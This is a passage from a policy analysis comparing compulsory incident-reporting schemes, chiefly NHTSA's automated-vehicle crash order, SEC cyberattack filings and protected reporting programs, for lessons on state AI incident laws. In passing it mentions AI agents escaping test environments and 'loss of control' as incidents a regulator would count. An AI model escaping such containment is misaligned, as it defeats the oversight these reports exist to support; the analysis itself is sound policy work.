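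This is one company's report about the speed of its research, and a developer might be more careful, or more evasive, when reporting an accident. Anthropic also invited the scrutiny, which a developer with more to hide might not do. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence wouldn't need an invitation, but the reporting sections of the three state laws don't grant that right.

### Which way each difference points

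The most promising difference is that there are few AI developers, but this helps only if officials make use of it. The most serious obstacle is probably that a model's behavior is hard to explain and developers keep training details secret, because a better reporting form can't remove either problem.

| Difference | Data breach | AI incident | Likely effect on AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of events | Often partial, and the intruder's plans are unknown | Logs can show most actions and some written reasoning | More detailed, if the developer keeps the logs |
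| Cause | Usually a way in that investigators can find | The reason a model acted may have no agreed explanation | Vaguer, sometimes honestly |
| Responsibility | The company is partly a victim | The developer reports on its own product | Vaguer about failed safeguards |
| Trade secrets | The cause is seldom valuable to competitors | The cause may lie in secret training methods | Vaguer in public, perhaps less so to officials |
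| Measure of harm | People affected and types of data | No common unit | Harder to compare |
| Reader | A person who can protect themselves without knowing the cause | An authority that often needs the cause to act | A missing cause does more damage |
| Number of companies | Thousands | Perhaps a dozen | Better, if officials ask questions, but public summaries may be thin |
| Recurrence | Often limited to one company or one software flaw | Possible wherever the model runs | More valuable when specific, but costlier for the developer to write |
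| Outside checking | Rare before the company sends a notice | Voluntary evaluators at some developers | Better where evaluators can see the evidence |

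## What more detailed compulsory reports have disclosed

Companies that develop self-driving cars have been filing compulsory AI incident reports since 2021. That June, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays alert.

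NHTSA asks for far more than the four items in the state AI laws, and it publishes most of the answers. Companies have given a good deal of detail about what happened in each crash but much less about why the software failed, which the form doesn't cover.

### What the crash order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five-day deadline also applies to automated-driving crashes that led to a tow. Less serious automated-driving crashes are due by the 15th of the following month, except that the company can leave out those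 in which another vehicle struck the car and did under $1,000 of damage.

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. So a company can't postpone the deadline by taking weeks to decide whether the crash qualifies, as a developer might under SB 53.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) counts 137 data elements in the public file up to July 2024, before NHTSA shortened the incident report form. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to that earlier version, many of these elements only record that the company answered "unknown" or claimed confidentiality. Those entries are still useful because they let a reader distinguish facts the company doesn't have from facts it wasn't asked to report. A company that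 can't answer a question must explain why.

If a company learns something materially new after a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month. This requirement covers nine fields, including the worst injury and a free-text account of the crash. In one update, Tesla recorded a previously unannounced hospitalization from an earlier crash. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to look for new facts. NHTSA expects updates to only 9% of driver-assistance reports and 4% of five-day reports on automated driving.

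The 2025 version is looser than its predecessors. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and the ten-day deadline for updating those reports. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and ended monthly filings to confirm that nothing had happened. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the crashes that mattered most. New York and Illinois, which have 72-hour deadlines, could have the same problem if nobody is ready to act on a fast report.

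NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare, with an engineer spending an hour and two managers and a lawyer spending 20 minutes each. The carmakers' trade association questioned the estimates, and they are probably low for a fatal crash. Still, by these estimates, reporting is a routine task, very different from a breach investigation run by lawyers.

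### The same crash with and without its narrative

Companies can claim confidentiality for only three answers: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. For about a year, Tesla claimed confidentiality for every narrative about its robotaxis. No other operator of automated cars did so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026 Tesla refiled the reports without the claim, so readers can now compare the two versions. The table shows a crash in Austin in July 2025.

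| | With the narrative redacted | With the narrative public |
|---|---|---|
| System | Automated driving, engaged | Same |
| Crash | Hit a fixed object at 8 mph | Same |
| Injury | Minor, no hospital | Same |
| What happened | A stock notice that the text may contain confidential business information | The car had stopped and wouldn't go forward. The safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove the car left, over a curb and into a metal fence. |

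Readers of the redacted version would have blamed the software, when a person had been driving by remote control. The form has a field for remote operation, but Tesla didn't use it to report any until a Houston crash in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In the Austin case, the public could learn who was driving only from the narrative.

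In another case, a fixed field cast doubt on the narrative. Tesla wrote that one of its cars "came to a stop" in an Austin parking lot before an SUV reversed into it, but entered "Backing" in the field for the car's movement before the crash. One of the two must be wrong or incomplete, and an official who has both knows to ask Tesla about the discrepancy.

The redactions also hid facts that favored Tesla. In six of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into a stationary Tesla. Electrek, which had criticized the secrecy for months, concluded from the full narratives that most of the crashes weren't the software's fault. Tesla had argued that disclosure would harm it financially by helping competitors judge its progress. A redaction is therefore poor evidence that a company is hiding something embarrassing.

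Other operators wrote full accounts from early on. In an October 2021 report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, said an SUV had hit its car from behind after the car stopped for pedestrians in a San Francisco crosswalk. The public copy leaves out only the exact day and the street names. Waymo (2025) also publishes data linked to these reports, with the dates and zip codes that NHTSA withholds.

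Companies can still redact their reports easily. Once a company files a proper confidentiality claim, NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel rules, so text may be redacted in the public file even though no one has ruled on the claim. Tesla still redacts almost everything in its driver-assistance reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, told NHTSA that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law. The agency still receives the full text, so redaction limits only what the public learns.

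### What companies still leave out

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied 3,773 automated-driving filings from 2021 to August 2026. After removing duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope, Jang had a language model judge from the narratives whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police, then checked those judgments against the fixed fields.

| Recorded in a fixed field | Crashes | Narrative doesn't mention it |
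|---|---|---|
| An injury | 241 | At least 18 (7.5%) |
| An air bag going off | 112 | At least 20 (18%) |
| The name of a police agency | 512 | At least 237 (46%) |

These are minimum figures, because Jang looked for omissions only where the model had classified a crash as not worth reporting. Most of the omissions may not have been deliberate, since a writer who has just ticked "air bag" may see no reason to repeat it. But if the form had consisted only of a "short and plain statement", as California's nearly does, those facts would have been missing.

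Companies' wording can also mislead a reader about which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded in the fixed fields indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model, given only the narratives, reached that conclusion in seven. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing, which influenced the model even though it was instructed to judge by the points of contact. An official with 15 minutes for a report might make the same mistakes, though the model's results don't prove that a human reader would.

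Fixed fields have their own weaknesses. When no human was driving, Waymo entered "None" for the type of operator, while Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, entered "Remote". A researcher who counted only "None" entries as driverless would have found 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Towing is also an unreliable sign of damage, because operators tow cars that can't restart by themselves even after a light bump. State AI offices would have similar trouble comparing reports if developers defined "internal use" or "loss of control" differently.

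Cruise is also the clearest case of a company filling in a detailed form but leaving out the worst fact. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA on time but didn't mention the dragging in that report or in its ten-day update. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a further $500,000.

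NHTSA could penalize Cruise because companies that fail to respond to the order "timely, fully, or truthfully" face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Under the state AI laws, a developer that left out a fact as important as the one Cruise omitted might still have sent a "compliant document", although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply.

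Some companies have little to report because they never collected the information. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month after it happened. Consumer Reports cites the investigators' finding that Ford collected data from its cars through programs it had not designed for crash reporting. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes whenever they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which already covers information from any source.

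The Ford crashes help show that a report can be vague because the company knows little about the incident. Makers of automated cars and makers of driver-assistance systems use the same form and face the same penalties. But NHTSA says automated cars tend to record and transmit far more data, so their makers can usually report quickly and in detail, while a driver-assistance company may depend on what a customer tells it. An AI developer that didn't monitor its agents would have the same problem as Ford, however many questions a state put on its form.

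Even the fullest narratives rarely explain the software's behavior. Tesla reported that its cars had hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole, but did not say why the system had failed to avoid them. The form also has no question about repairs, because NHTSA handles those through its recall system. Reports under the crash order therefore give good answers to two of the five questions a useful report should answer: what happened and how much harm it did. Answers to the other three mostly depend on what NHTSA does next.

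### What NHTSA and researchers have done with the reports

NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it can request mileage, road conditions and other details when it follows up on a report. It also checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo over 22 incidents, some of which it knew about from reports under its crash-reporting order. Waymo cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, or had seemed to disobey traffic controls. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because they could hit chains and gates. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Both investigations began because NHTSA could compare similar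 incidents, which it couldn't have done if each company had reported only "a collision".

Other companies don't always benefit from these reports. In September 2025, four months after Waymo's recall, a Tesla turned into an Austin parking lot and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Another did the same in Dallas the following May at 5 mph. The hazard was already public, but the code that fixed it belonged to Waymo. Telling AI developers about a competitor's incident could likewise warn them what to test for without showing them how to fix the problem.

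NHTSA also checks whether companies follow the reporting rules. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, the agency opened an audit because it had found "numerous" reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA could spot the late filings only because the form required the date of the crash. The public may not learn much from Tesla's answers, since the company asked NHTSA to withhold "in perpetuity" the information it had marked as confidential.

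The reports are much less useful for comparing companies, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of miles each fleet drives. A company with a hundred crashes over fifty million miles is safer, other things equal, than one with ten crashes over one million, but the public file shows only the crash counts. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the counts are good for monitoring incidents but can't support claims about relative risk without a measure of exposure.

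Researchers therefore depend on whatever mileage companies choose to publish, and can't calculate crash rates for a company that publishes none. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) matched 648 Waymo crashes in four cities to 116 million miles, a figure estimated from Waymo's announcements of mileage milestones. The true mileage could plausibly be anywhere from 100 million to 130 million, so the highest plausible crash rate is 30% above the lowest. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers in the same areas.

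Jang avoided the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Among rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, the ratio of hitting another car to being hit was about one-eighth as high for automated cars as for human drivers. This suggests that automated cars are good at not hitting the car in front, but it doesn't show how often they crash overall.

Several commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage, but it declined in May 2026, saying that this would change the order's purpose and add to companies' work. An AI regulator will lack a similar figure, because the state laws don't require developers to report how much they ran their models. Ten escapes from a test environment could be alarming in a thousand runs but reassuring in a billion. Adding the number of runs to a periodic summary would be easy, though an agent's "run" is a far less standard unit than a mile.

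### Cyberattack filings by listed companies

The cyberattack rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has produced less specific reports. The SEC adopted it in July 2023 for companies listed on US markets, and it took effect that December. Within four business days of deciding that an attack was material, a company had to describe the important aspects of its nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business. If the company didn't know some of these details yet, it had to say so and amend the filing within four business days of learning them.

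The SEC's first draft, in 2022, would also have required companies to disclose when they discovered the attack, whether it was still going on, whether the intruder took data, and whether they had fixed the problem. The SEC dropped those items after many commenters objected that such details could help attackers. The final rule also let companies omit technical information if disclosing it would hamper their response, and it let the US Attorney General delay a filing to protect national security or public safety.

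About three-quarters of listed companies that reported cyberattacks in 2024 left out the attack vector, which is unsurprising because the rule didn't specifically require it. The rule did explicitly require companies to report the impact, yet fewer than 10% of disclosures described it in detail, by the Paul Hastings count. This is the best evidence that requiring companies to disclose something doesn't ensure that they describe it in detail.

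Two less damning explanations are that four days is early to know what an attack will cost, and that some companies filed before they had decided whether the attack was material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different section of the form for such cases. The later amendments would be a better test, since by then a company should know the attack's impact.

The SEC has sometimes punished vagueness. In October 2024 it fined four technology companies between $990,000 and $4 million each for misleading investors about intrusions connected to SolarWinds, a software supplier that hackers had compromised. One of them, Check Point, knew of the intrusion but described its risks in generic terms. The statements predated the new rule. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was penalizing companies for omitting details that didn't matter to investors. In May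 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the new rule, partly because a public filing during an attack can help the attackers.

Crash reports and cyberattack filings are both mostly public, and neither comes with protection from lawsuits. The most obvious difference is that NHTSA uses dozens of fixed questions, while the SEC asked for a few paragraphs. But a crash also has witnesses, and often a police report, so a company gains little by being vague about it. That may partly explain why crash reports disclose more. If so, reports of AI incidents inside a laboratory would be closer to cyberattack filings.

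### Two schemes that protect the reporter

A third US regime would combine a long list of questions with legal protection. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 for sectors such as energy, water and hospitals. The act gives a company 72 hours to report a substantial attack to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Reports must include the systems affected, the weakness the attacker exploited, the attacker's methods and the defenses in place. The company must also send updates until the incident is over.

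In return, nobody can use the report as evidence in court, and submitting it doesn't forfeit legal privilege. If CISA believes a company failed to report, it can demand more information, by subpoena if necessary. In principle, these provisions address nearly every reason breach notices leave out the cause.

But the duty doesn't begin until CISA issues a final rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, noted in June 2026 that the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after the act passed. Khan expects the same difficulty in defining "critical safety incident". The act's first four years therefore don't show whether protected companies write better reports, but they do show that a demanding law can produce fewer reports than a crude one.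 NHTSA, by contrast, issued its order under powers it already had, began collecting reports within weeks, and corrected the details in three later amendments.

Aviation has tested protection for much longer, though in a voluntary scheme. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

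The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions before they remove the names. They publish many of the reports and send out warnings about hazards. The program has received about two million reports.

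That number is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a neutral body that protects them, but weaker evidence about companies. A pilot wants to protect a license, while an AI developer is worried about lawsuits, from which the aviation scheme doesn't offer immunity. A channel for a developer's engineers to report near misses would be a closer parallel. Because pilots choose whether to report, the scheme also can't show how common a mistake is.

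### Which features go with informative reports

No one has run an experiment in which similar companies reported under different rules. Some features have direct evidence because researchers can compare parts of the same report or versions of the same filing. For the others, the evidence comes from comparing regimes that also differ in many other ways.

| Feature | Evidence | What remains inference |
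|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Crash forms record injuries, air bags and police involvement that the narratives omit | That fields would work as well for causes, which are harder to put into categories |
| Compulsory updates | Tesla added a hospital injury, but Cruise's update repeated its omission | That updates would supply missing causes |
| An agency that asks again | NHTSA turned groups of reports into investigations, and at least one led to a recall | That companies write more fully because they expect questions |
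| Limits on redaction | Tesla's fixed fields stayed public while it hid every narrative | That a stricter limit wouldn't make narratives shorter |
| Protection from liability | Pilots report their own mistakes in large numbers | That companies would do the same |
| Publication | Outsiders found contradictions, omissions and inconsistent answers | That public reports are franker than confidential ones |

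Fixed fields have the strongest support. They also take little effort and make omissions visible. They work best for questions with short answers, which is a reason to split the cause into parts, as the European code does.

Follow-up is probably as important, although it is harder to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), written at the governor's request, suggests that existing agencies could often handle the problems that reports reveal without new powers specific to AI. NHTSA, for example, could already demand answers and oversee recalls before it issued the order, whereas Cal OES has neither power under SB 53. Even NHTSA has limited time for follow-up, since it budgets 15 minutes each for three-quarters of the reports it receives.

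Protection and publication may conflict. The crash order shows that companies will publish detailed accounts without any protection, at least when the account mostly describes another driver hitting their car. The Cruise case suggests that they become less forthcoming when the facts are damaging. Khan, writing about the safety reports that developers publish, proposes that an official should rule on disputed redactions and that a regulator should hold a complete confidential copy. NHTSA's system already works roughly this way, except that its rulings can come long after the public needed the information. An AI regulator could publish the fixed answers at once and keep the explanation of the cause confidential for a set period. Researchers could then count the answers, and a developer's lawyers would have one less reason to edit the explanation, though they would still worry that a court might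 order the company to hand it over.
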